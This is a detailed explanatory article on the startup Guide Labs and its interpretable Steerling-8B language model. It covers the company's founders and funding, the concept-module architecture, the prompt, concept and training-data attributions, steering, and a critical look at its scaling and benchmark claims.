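# Guide Labs and its interpretable language models

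## Who founded Guide Labs, who funds it, and what has it released?

Guide Labs is a San Francisco startup that trains language models whose outputs people can break down into ideas they can name. Its main release is Steerling-8B, whose weights it published in February 2026. Guide Labs thinks developers should design a model's architecture, data and training from the beginning so that people can explain the model, because it believes nobody can reliably debug or trust a model they do not understand. Most developers instead train a model first and leave it to later research to work out how the model reaches its answers.

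A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it has to fill, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those scores. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. This first stage of training produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow requests. Developers train a base model further on examples of requests and suitable replies to get an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Running a finished model is called inference.

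This process does not attach a meaning to any single parameter, so a person who wants to know why a model turned down a job applicant cannot look the reason up. Researchers usually respond with post-hoc interpretability, in which they try to explain a model after its developers have trained it without regard to explanation. Guide Labs instead constrains the training so that certain specified explanations of the output hold by design, an approach it calls inherent interpretability. In Steerling, a stage just before the output rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder. A concept is a topic, a tone or some other idea that a person can recognise. "Inherently interpretable" covers only the specified explanations, and does not mean that anyone understands every part of the model.

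Guide Labs has aimed at expert and regulated work from the start. In *Guide Labs* (2024), its launch post on the website of its startup accelerator, Y Combinator, the company named medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields where an answer without a reason is not enough. By November of that year it had particular users in mind, including a loan officer checking whether a model relies on an applicant's race or gender, and a biologist adjusting a protein's properties while a model designs it. The company also complained that when a commercial model returns a wrong answer, the customer can reword the prompt, add examples or switch suppliers, but has no good way of telling which of these will help.

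### The founders

Julius Adebayo, the chief executive, is the only founder all the accounts agree on. He holds two master's degrees and a 2022 doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News. Y Combinator's *Guide Labs* profile lists the company's founding year as 2023, its batch as Winter 2024 and its team size as nine. Some accounts give 2024 as the founding year, probably because of the batch.

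Sources disagree about who founded the company with Adebayo. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the company's first announcement of a model that size, lists Aya Abdelsalam Ismail as co-founder and chief science officer, and press reports from 2026 also name her as Adebayo's co-founder. Accounts from the Y Combinator period name Fulton Wang instead. Wang is an author of *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which the company lists among its team's earlier work, but he is not one of the nine people credited on Steerling's technical report. Y Combinator lists Adebayo as the only active founder.

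Wang's absence from Y Combinator's list is weak evidence, because the list also leaves out Ismail, whom the company calls a co-founder. Guide Labs now presents Adebayo and Ismail as its founders. Wang's part in starting the company, and what became of it, remain unclear.

Both current founders had worked on the problem for years. Ismail's earlier papers include one on saliency-guided training, which trains a network to ignore input features with noisy gradients (a gradient measures how much the output shifts when an input feature changes slightly). According to Guide Labs' team page, the reason for this work was that a model that relies on such features gives unreliable explanations. The method changes the model's training and leaves the explanation tool alone, and Guide Labs takes the same approach.

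Ismail and Adebayo later worked together on *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, which made image generators route their computation through concepts that people can understand. A companion project did the same for a language model that designs proteins, so that a biochemist could increase or decrease a property of the protein. Steerling applies this idea to ordinary text at a larger scale.

The paper on error discovery presents a method that groups a model's predictions by similar influences from the training data, so that a cluster of errors can be traced to the training examples that may have caused it. This anticipates the company's promise to connect outputs with training data. The paper is a slightly odd fit with the rest because its method is post-hoc, meaning it works on an already trained model, so the team evidently sees some value in such tools.

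### The case against explaining models afterwards

The company's best-known argument comes from Adebayo's research. Many tools for explaining image classifiers produce a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive. These maps often look convincing, for example by highlighting the dog when the model answers "dog". In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published a way to check whether a map depends on what the model learned.

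Adebayo (2024) describes a version of the test in *Interpretable Intelligence*. The tester replaces the weights in the last layer of a working classifier with random numbers, which wrecks its ability to tell objects apart, then runs the explanation tool on both the damaged and intact models. If the tool's maps reflect how a model reaches its answer, the maps for the two models should differ. Adebayo shows the output of fifteen methods on a damaged model, and the pictures would still look plausible to a person.

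Failing this test nearly disqualifies a method, because a map that barely changes when the weights do must get its shape from something else, most likely the image. But the test judges each method separately, and some passed in the 2018 paper. Guide Labs cites that paper on its website for the much broader claim that explanations of ordinary models are "mostly unrelated to the model's decision-making process", which a test of saliency maps can't establish. Adebayo is more careful in the essay, where he grants that these tools can give real insight to someone who uses them with care and knows how the model was trained.

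He thinks the fault lies in the models. An explanation tool has to assume that a model organises information in a certain way, but ordinary training does not impose that organisation. The model may represent one concept in several ways, and the tool cannot identify which of them matters for a given answer.

He makes the same complaint about sparse autoencoders, currently among the most popular tools for studying the inside of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to name each feature. Adebayo cites work by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues in which partly random versions of these networks did as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures, including how interpretable the features seemed. He also cites evidence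 that the method finds different features when researchers start it from different random numbers. The Korznikov and Galichin result dates from February 2026, so Adebayo must have added it when he revised the essay that March. It supports the company's bet but came too late to have been the reason for it.

The essay's other main example, a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, shows that a model can perform well without a sensible internal picture. The model gives almost perfect turn-by-turn directions, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by its behaviour, the map had impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

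All of this is a decent case for distrusting untested explanations, but a much weaker one for thinking that built-in explanations are better. A concept that developers build into a model could still carry information that its label does not cover, or affect the output less than its score suggests, and only experiments on the model can rule that out. Adebayo's description of Steerling as "fully transparent by design" also goes too far, because most of the model is still an ordinary large neural network and the concepts come in only near the end.

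### Funding

Guide Labs says it raised $9.3 million in its seed round, an early stage of startup funding. Initialized Capital led the round. Tectonic Ventures, Lombard Street Ventures, Pioneer Fund, Y Combinator and E14 Fund also invested, along with several individuals whom the company did not name.

Guide Labs announced the funding on its blog on 17 November 2024, though press reports make it look more recent. On 8 December 2025, Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs* reported that the company had closed a $9 million seed round. This is almost certainly the same money with the figure rounded down, and the report came out in a week when the company was publishing a series of technical results. There is no public sign of a later round. In November 2026 the company's home page, Guide Labs' *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, still listed the same six investors.

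### What the company has released

Guide Labs claimed to have built an interpretable language model before Steerling. In its March 2024 launch post, the company wrote that it had developed models that explain their reasoning. In its funding announcement that November, it described a language model "at the billion parameter scale" that could give the human-understandable factors behind an output, cite the relevant context and identify the training data with the most effect. It also wrote that this did not reduce performance. The company offered to let selected organisations test the model, but published no weights with the announcement.

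Guide Labs began publishing its work in detail in December 2025, with four posts in a week. The first, on 2 December, introduced Atlas, its system for building a library of concepts and labelling training text with them. On 4 December the company described the causal diffusion language model, the type of network Steerling uses. It learns to fill in hidden tokens, so it can work on several positions at once instead of writing one token at a time. The post of 6 December announced the eight-billion-parameter model, and Ismail and colleagues wrote that interpretability imposes a "fixed tax", a small loss that stays constant as the model grows. On 8 December the company added PRISM, a family of smaller models, from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, that show which patterns in the training data influenced a prediction.

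Guide Labs released the large model eleven weeks later, on 23 February 2026, publishing the weights of the base model and the code for running it. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's announcement, promised that users could link any stretch of generated text to the prompt, to concepts and to training data, and could strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The announcement named no licence, and the licence determines whether a business may build on the weights or only study them. "Open-weight" is therefore a safer description of the model than "open-source".

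Guide Labs then released the FineWeb Concept Atlas on 5 March. It is a dataset of 10 billion tokens of web text in which the Atlas system has labelled each passage by concept, using 16,790 concepts in all. It has less than one per cent as many tokens as Steerling's training data, and about half as many concepts as the 33,732 that the company supplied to the model. Outsiders can use it to judge the quality of the labelling, but not to see everything that went into Steerling.

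Clarity, the company's first product for people who do not write code, opened on 3 June as an invitation-only research preview. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, present it as a chatbot with a panel of explanations beside the conversation. The panel lists the most common concepts in the chat, and when the user clicks on a passage, it shows the concepts behind that passage instead. It also shows the pieces of training text most similar to what the model has just written. Clarity did not at first show which parts of the prompt mattered, but Plant and Guo listed that as a planned feature.

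The second addition is a steering button, which lets the user search for a concept and turn it up or down. In one demonstration, the user asks about the fauna of Africa and gets an answer about land animals. When the user amplifies "Marine Sea Life", the answer is about fish instead. Plant and Guo admit that rewording the prompt can often achieve the same result. They put more emphasis on suppression, which is meant to work even when the prompt encourages the suppressed concept. In their example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, but after the user suppresses a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral.

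They write that this should give people more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but it is weak evidence for that. One description without gendered words doesn't show how the model would rank two applicants, and a model can treat women unfairly while using neutral language. The example does show that a user can change the wording through a concept, which is useful, but a test of fairness in hiring would have to look at hiring decisions.

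Clarity runs on an instruction-tuned version of Steerling, while the February release was the base model. Further training can change a model's behavior, so a measurement on one version may not hold for the other.

Clarity was a demonstration when it launched. Plant and Guo invite companies to become partners but name none, and no customer appears to have confirmed a relationship with Guide Labs on its own site.

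Guide Labs focused mostly on research for the rest of 2026. On 25 June it published a post on cell editing, which returns to biology, where the team had earlier worked on proteins. The post covers single-cell counterfactuals, which are a model's predictions of what a cell would look like if some property were different. The company calls the workflow "explain and edit", the same pairing of explanation and control that it offers for text. Steerling's technical report also dates from June and reached the preprint server arXiv in August, so the full account of the model came out months after its weights. On 13 August the company published a post on how interpretability changes with model size. Its most recent post, on 29 October, is about inference for interpretable text-diffusion models, which suggests that the company is now working on how to run its models as well as how to train them.

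### How the press received it

Coverage of the February release tended to repeat the company's boldest claim, often in simpler form. MIT News quotes Tim Fernholz's article on the technology news site TechCrunch, which says every token "can be traced back to its origins in the LLM's training data". A day after the release, Çelebi (2026) made much the same claim in *New Steerling-8B model can trace every single word back to its training*, on the trade site Dataconomy, and described the model as open-sourced.

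In the February demonstration, Guide Labs showed how the concepts in a passage were spread across broad sources such as Wikipedia. Clarity finds training passages that resemble the output. Neither identifies the document from which Steerling got a word. A passage can closely resemble the output without having affected it, and if a thousand documents state the same fact, similarity alone doesn't show which one was the origin. Readers could easily think Steerling can identify the source document, because the company wrote that it could trace tokens to the training data that "drove the output".

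At least one outside developer went beyond the press release by running Steerling on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia. The developer's article for Classmethod, *Can You See What's Inside?*, presents token tracing as the company's claim. A successful run confirms that the weights work on a desktop machine, but not that the explanations are right. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, someone raised that doubt in a post titled *Steerling-8B*, asking whether the labelled concepts necessarily have any causal effect on what the model decides.

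## How does Steerling-8B connect its output to concepts, prompts and training data?

Steerling builds on the concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An image classifier with a concept bottleneck first predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance, then works out its answer from those predictions alone. Koh's team tested such models on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. A person could correct a concept the model got wrong, and the answer would change accordingly. These corrections made the models substantially more accurate.

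A fixed list of concepts may be enough to name a bird, but it leaves out most of what goes into a picture or a paragraph. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) therefore added a second, unlabelled channel for whatever the list misses, along with a training penalty that discourages the two channels from carrying the same information. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) later trained protein models of up to three billion parameters with 718 concepts, in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*. They made the output stage a single linear layer, so a biochemist can read from its weights how much a concept favours each amino acid. Steerling has the listed concepts, the unlabelled channel, the training penalty and the linear output layer.

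This history makes it hard to accept the title of Guide Labs' February launch post, "The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model". *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) had already used the words "inherently interpretable" for a text generator built on Llama 3, a model about the size of Steerling, and had also claimed to be first. But Sun and colleagues added the concepts by fine-tuning a finished model, and their concepts were just the labels of small datasets, such as four kinds of news story. Guide Labs trained Steerling from scratch on general text with tens of thousands of named concepts, which does seem to be new. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, which is a safer claim.

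### What "inherently interpretable" requires

The company's technical report gives the term a definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, treat a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a card that tells people what the variable represents. The definition has five conditions, and three of them concern the variable:

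- It must be part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the variable.
- The alteration must be of a kind that the model met in training.

The other two concern the card. It must accurately describe what the variable carries, and the variables together must account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, with the remainder disclosed. The definition doesn't set the tolerance or the share, so whether a model counts as inherently interpretable depends on the thresholds someone picks.

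A model can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of turning the variable down, but the variable's label would mislead. This is concept leakage, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that earlier research found concept bottlenecks prone to it.

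### Atlas: where the named concepts come from

To train Steerling this way, Guide Labs needed a large amount of text labelled with concepts. Atlas, its labelling system, started with 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and question-and-answer text. It split them into 44 million chunks of whole sentences, each chunk about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open-weight language model, then wrote tags for every chunk. A passage about finding rare Pokémon got tags such as "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informative". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

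Many of these tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", mean nearly the same thing. The team turned each tag into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters. Mistral scored the clusters for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It then gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Madsen and colleagues report that several rounds of merging near-duplicates left a library of 33,732 concepts.

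They later break the same number down differently, as roughly 33,606 concepts from the clusters plus about 126 labels that the team chose itself for tone, demographic references and alignment. The difference is small, but the hand-picked labels include the ones that someone checking a model for bias would probably look at first.

Finally, the team trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign concepts to any text, and ran it over the whole corpus of 11 billion chunks. The labels lost some accuracy at each step. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present, an AI judge gave the original tags an average of 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the annotator's predictions 2.94. Steerling learned from these predictions, so its training labels were typically only a moderate fit. The judge was Mistral, which had also written the tags and named the clusters. People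 who checked small samples of the tags and merged concepts scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which suggests that Mistral's scores for them weren't inflated. In a separate study, people answered questions about the concept names.

### Filling in blanks, 64 tokens at a time

Steerling is a masked diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in hidden tokens rather than by writing from left to right. During training, the software picks a masking rate, replaces roughly that share of the tokens with a mask token, and has the model predict the originals. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks. It fills the position where it is most confident, reprocesses the whole block, and repeats until no masks remain. Then it starts the next block.

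Each position can draw on every other position in its block, including later ones, and on earlier blocks, but not on later blocks. The software can therefore store and reuse its calculations for finished blocks, as with a left-to-right model, whereas a standard masked diffusion model has to recompute the entire text at every step. An earlier method called Block Diffusion has the same pattern but trains on two copies of each text, one masked and one clean. Guide Labs drops the clean copy, which roughly halves the computation needed for training.

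The company chose this kind of model for two reasons. Concepts usually stretch over several words, so it helps to predict several positions together. The mask token also helps measure how much a word in the prompt mattered, which requires comparing the prompt with a version that lacks the word. Steerling's training included masks throughout, so masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input. A left-to-right model is not trained on text with gaps, so any change in its output might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

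This is a good solution to a real problem, but a mask marks a hidden word rather than an empty position. The comparison therefore measures the effect of hiding the word, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out.

### The concept module

For each position, the main network produces a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, *h* goes straight to the output head, which holds a list of the same length, *W<sub>y</sub>*, for each token *y* in the vocabulary. The output head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's logit.

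Steerling first splits *h* into parts. One small network estimates how active each known concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another does the same for about 100,000 unknown concepts. Each concept also has a learned direction, which is a vector as long as *h*. Multiplying every known concept's activation by its direction and adding them all up gives *k̂*. The unknown concepts give *û* in the same way. The residual *ε* is whatever is left:

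*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*, where *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*

The output head receives *h̄*. Because the head only multiplies and adds, each logit splits in the same way:

logit of *y* = *k̂*·*W<sub>y</sub>* + *û*·*W<sub>y</sub>* + *ε*·*W<sub>y</sub>*

A known concept *i* with activation *k<sub>i</sub>* and direction *K<sub>i</sub>* contributes *k<sub>i</sub>*(*K<sub>i</sub>*·*W<sub>y</sub>*). The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so each token's explanation has at most 160 concepts.

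Suppose the model completes "The court will hear the" with "appeal". The numbers in this table are invented. In the last column, a random direction replaces the first concept's direction.

| Part of the logit for "appeal" | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "Appellate procedure" | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × −1.0 = −0.9 |
| Known concept "Formal tone" | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
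| An unknown concept | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **6.0** |

The total is the same in both columns because the residual makes up the difference. Substituting the definition of *ε* into the first equation cancels *k̂* and *û*, leaving *h̄* = *h*. So, according to the report's equations, the module passes its input state to the output head unchanged unless someone intervenes. The sum would be exact even if every concept were meaningless, so its exactness is not evidence that the labels are right.

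In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues described the company's earlier, stricter design, a module with no residual, so anything the concepts missed was lost. Madsen and colleagues tried both versions and kept the residual because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

The algebra gives some support to the doubt on LessWrong about whether the labelled concepts affect the model's decisions. In *simulus shortform*, simulus compared the module to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output head. Whether the concepts matter depends on how training shapes *h* and its parts.

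### How training gives the concepts content

Steerling-8B is trained to reduce a set of penalties, called losses. The main loss penalizes poor predictions of masked tokens, and three others apply to the concepts.

The concept loss ties known concepts to the Atlas labels. A label tells the model that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The software therefore combines the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

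*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

If two tokens each have an activation of 0.5 for a concept, the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that the concept is present, and the loss compares this with the label. Atlas marks concepts as present but never as absent, and Guide Labs regards a missing label as unknown. The formula still counts the concept as absent, so each concept that the annotator overlooked trains the model slightly towards missing it too.

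The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of *h* after subtracting the labelled concepts. This makes the residual smaller because the unknown concepts represent what Atlas has no label for, so a small residual doesn't mean that a person can interpret most of the prediction.

The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. Duplication can make the model harder to steer. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, actively removing concept information from the unlabelled channel during training raised the rate at which they could steer the model to the right kind of news story from 52% to 85%. Without that step, the model could get the same information from the unlabelled channel and bypass the concepts. Guide Labs' penalty detects only linear relationships, which Madsen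 and colleagues argue are the right kind to remove because the output head is linear too.

Teacher forcing is one of two further techniques that control what reaches the output head during training. The trainers replace the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, which protects the output head from bad early predictions. It also limits leakage, because it overwrites activations that could carry extra information. They did this every time at first and half the time by the end of the main training run. During a shorter second run, they phased it out for the known concepts because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. That is sensible, but it also removes the protection against leakage.

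The other technique, residual dropout, randomly removes the residual at a set rate, which the team raised from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second run. When the residual is missing, the output head has to rely on the concepts, and the model does badly if they carry little of the information needed for the output. This pushes the model to put useful information in the concepts during training.

All of this encourages the concepts to match their names but doesn't guarantee it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that the concept-based models it compares enforce the meaning of their concepts through a loss rather than the architecture. Steerling's architecture guarantees that the sum holds, but only measurement can show whether the concept named "Appellate procedure" represents appellate procedure.

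### Three kinds of attribution

Guide Labs presents its explanations of prompts, concepts and training data side by side, though they are not equally strong.

The concept explanation is the most exact, since the software takes it directly from the sum. For a passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions over the tokens and ranks the totals. But this covers only the last step, from *h* to the logit, and not how the many earlier layers produced *h*. The ranking can also mislead about why the model chose one word over another. If "Appellate procedure" adds 3.6 to the logit for "appeal" and 3.6 to the logit for "case", it will rank highly in the explanation of "appeal" even though it didn't make that word more likely relative to "case".

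Steerling connects its output to the prompt with integrated gradients, an established method for estimating how much each part of an input matters. The software moves in small steps from the vector for the mask token towards the vector for the actual word, measuring at each step how sensitive the output logit is to the change. It then averages these sensitivities and multiplies the result by the distance covered. The model seems to have been trained only on the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues write that it was trained on the states along it. Training uses masks and actual words, never a blend of the two. A simple check is to mask the word, run the model again and see how far the logit moves, which is how the report defines input attribution before it turns to integrated gradients.

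The training-data explanation is a similarity search. When the annotator labelled the corpus, the team also saved a vector for each of the 11 billion chunks. To explain a passage, the software averages Steerling's hidden states over it, uses a small network to translate the average into the kind of vector the annotator produces, and looks up the closest chunks. The report defines similarity as measured by Steerling's own encoder, so that the result reflects how the model represents the text. But the saved vectors come from a different model, so the results depend on how well the small network translates between the two. When the team tested the index, a chunk's own vector was among the top ten results in 96.8% of 1,000 searches. This shows that the compressed index works, but it doesn't test the translation from Steerling.

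Even a perfect search would only find similar text. Madsen and colleagues write, "We do not claim training influence". Establishing influence would mean estimating how the model would have turned out without a given document, which they consider intractable at this scale. The launch post promised to trace output to the training data that "drove" it, and in March Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) still described tracing output to the training documents that "shaped" it. The company's summary of the technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, refers instead to the training data that the output "most resembles". Only the last wording is accurate, and the other two should have been corrected. Outsiders can't easily try the search because, according to Guide Labs, the public software package does not directly support it.

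### Steering

Users can also control the model through a concept's direction. The December post described steering as a simple edit to the sum, in which the user sets a concept's activation to zero or scales it up. The technical report describes a more forceful way to amplify a concept. The software adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer of the main network from a chosen one onwards, so the effect builds up before the hidden state reaches the concept module. Since some directions affect the output more than others, the software also adjusts the strength so that each concept's largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same.

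To suppress a concept, the software pushes the hidden state away from it, then lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept favours. It leaves the other tokens alone, because simple subtraction would raise the logits of any token that the concept disfavours. When the team tried it on a concept for academic and commercial publishing, simple subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

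*The Standard Interpretable Model*, which comes from outside the company, also notes that Steerling's interventions go into early layers, while the other models in its comparison change only the concept activations. If someone changes one activation in the final sum and holds everything else fixed, the sum predicts the new logit exactly. An intervention in an earlier layer first passes through the rest of the network and may change many other concepts and the residual, so the sum can't predict the result in advance.

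The model also had to be trained to respond to steering. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength, and the team concluded that the model had no experience of having directions added to it. The second run therefore included four short phases of steering practice on about 400 million tokens with token-by-token labels. One loss rewarded the model for activating the concept that the trainers had injected, and another for giving more probability to the words most characteristic of that concept. Using more of those words is partly what the model was trained to do when steered, so a good test of steering has to assess the whole text and not just count the words.

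## Does building in interpretability make the model weaker?

Guide Labs repeated its "fixed tax" claim in June 2026, when Madsen and colleagues described the performance lost to interpretability as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax". If they are right, the developer of a very large model would lose no more performance than Guide Labs did with its eight-billion-parameter model. If the loss grows with size, interpretable models will fall further behind other models as both get bigger, and few developers will want to build them.

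### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they chose four compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. At each budget they trained four to six models of different sizes, training the smaller ones on more text so that all of them used about the same compute. They then estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget, where loss here measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

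The lowest loss *L* falls as compute *C* rises, roughly according to a power law:

*L* = *a* × *C*<sup>*α*</sup>

For the left-to-right models, the exponent *α* was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For the diffusion models, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 13% when the exponent is −0.060 and by about 15% when it is −0.072.

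The loss fell faster with the module, so the gap between the interpretable and ordinary models isn't quite "fixed". If the module raised the loss by a fixed proportion, *a* would change and *α* would stay the same. A change in *α* means that the gap changes with compute, and here the change favours the interpretable models. If these trends continued, those models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

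Madsen and colleagues don't predict that. They attribute the steeper lines to the concept library, which has the same number of concepts at every model size. Their smallest network has about 10 million parameters, and adding the module brings the total to 83 million, so the module makes up 89% of the model. At eight billion parameters, the module makes up about 4%. The smallest interpretable models do badly because their library is far too big for them, which raises the left end of the line and makes it steeper.

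This explanation is probably right, but it weakens the evidence that interpretability causes a fixed performance loss. The experiment measures only the net effect, so the shrinking loss from the library could hide another loss from interpretability that grows with model size. To separate the two, Guide Labs could make the library grow with the model, or compare only models large enough for the library to be a small part of them.

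The experiment also covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" the company advertises. Its compute budgets run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3.09 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, a factor of about 50. Steerling took 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget. The models without the module stop at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, so the direct comparison ends at less than 1/700 of Steerling's compute.

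### Forecasting the large model

To forecast Steerling's loss from the small models, Madsen and colleagues used a second formula, in which *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

*L* = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A*<sub>P</sub>/*P*<sup>*α*</sup> + *A*<sub>D</sub>/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, at rates set by exponents fitted separately from the exponent above. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms), and Steerling reached 2.72. The simpler power law was much less accurate, predicting about 2.25.

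An error of 0.11 nats is fairly small, though not trivial. It means Steerling typically gave the correct token about 10% less probability than forecast. Based on the exponent of −0.072, closing the gap would take about 1.8 times as much compute.

A good forecast helps anyone planning a larger interpretable model, but it is little evidence of how much interpretability weakens a model, because developers can forecast ordinary models too. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, reports that the research institute predicted the benchmark score of a 2.7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3 points from four smaller ones. The fitted *L*<sub>∞</sub> is also hard to believe. For diffusion models it drops from 2.66 to 1.94 with the module, which would mean that labelled concepts help a model with unlimited resources predict text better. The 90% confidence interval for the second number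 runs from about 0.14 to 2.47, so the data barely constrain it.

### What the "fixed tax" leaves out

Because the residual leaves the main network's state unchanged, any loss of performance must come from the extra computation and the way training shapes that state. The loss is much larger without the residual. When Madsen and colleagues left it out of a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage (guessing gets 25%), levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

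This is hard to reconcile with the company's first announcement. Ismail and colleagues reported that models with and without the module had almost overlapping learning curves on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, but they were describing the version without a residual. The phrase "fixed tax" originally referred to that design, which the company later abandoned. Madsen and colleagues do not discuss the earlier result.

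The comparison also holds the type of network fixed. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because it makes explanations easier, so if diffusion makes a model weaker, that loss is also a result of building in interpretability, and the experiment does not measure it. The experiment also leaves out the work of labelling the training text. That work is probably minor, since the annotator has only about 0.6 billion parameters and, by a rough calculation, running it over the corpus took 2% to 3% as much compute as training Steerling.

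### The training run and its faults

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens with 320 Nvidia A100 processors, which took about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. The run finished without breaking down, but the resulting model was poor in several respects.

The first problem was the masking. The team raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% over the run, on the theory that a model should start with easy examples and move on to hard ones. Around the midpoint, when the share passed about half, scores began to fall on two benchmarks. On one of them, MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects, the score fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. With most of the text hidden, the model had too little context to learn from. The team noticed the decline but continued the run because it expected the scores to recover.

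The second problem was the data. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens were mathematics or code. Nobody noticed how much this mattered until the end, because the tests that the team ran along the way included neither subject. (The team also found problems with the concepts and with steering.)

Before continuing training, Guide Labs tested the masking in two short runs from the same checkpoint on the same data. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when the masking rate was chosen uniformly at random and fell to 28.0% with heavy masking, which is good evidence that heavy masking had caused the low score. Guide Labs then went back to uniform masking and trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, a stage known as mid-training.

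| Benchmark | Before mid-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.4% | 11.0% |

Mid-training fixed the model's weak general knowledge and basic mathematics, but its programming scores remained very low. This stage included practice in responding to steering, which seems to have done almost no harm to performance. In a short test with and without this practice, scores on five benchmarks each differed by less than two points, some higher and some lower.

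The masking fault also bears on the scaling claim. Guide Labs had first tried the rising schedule on a small model, where it looked very slightly better than uniform masking, and the harm appeared only in the full run. Building in interpretability could likewise weaken large models without the effect showing in small ones.

### Steerling against other open models

Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling comes within about 10% of comparable open models on average, even though those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The base averages below cover seven benchmarks and the instruction-tuned averages cover six, so a model's two averages can't be compared.

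| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Base average | Instruction-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The six other base models average 57.8, and Steerling is 6.2 points, or 11%, behind. The company's figure is about right for a comparison with the mean. But the mean includes two weak models, and Steerling is 23% behind the best model, OLMo 2. Some of OLMo 2's lead may come from different testing methods, since Guide Labs took the other models' scores from published reports. OLMo 2 gets 79.8 on a set of science questions where every other model gets between 45 and 54, which looks like the result of a different test format.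 Without that test, OLMo 2 is still almost 14 points ahead of Steerling.

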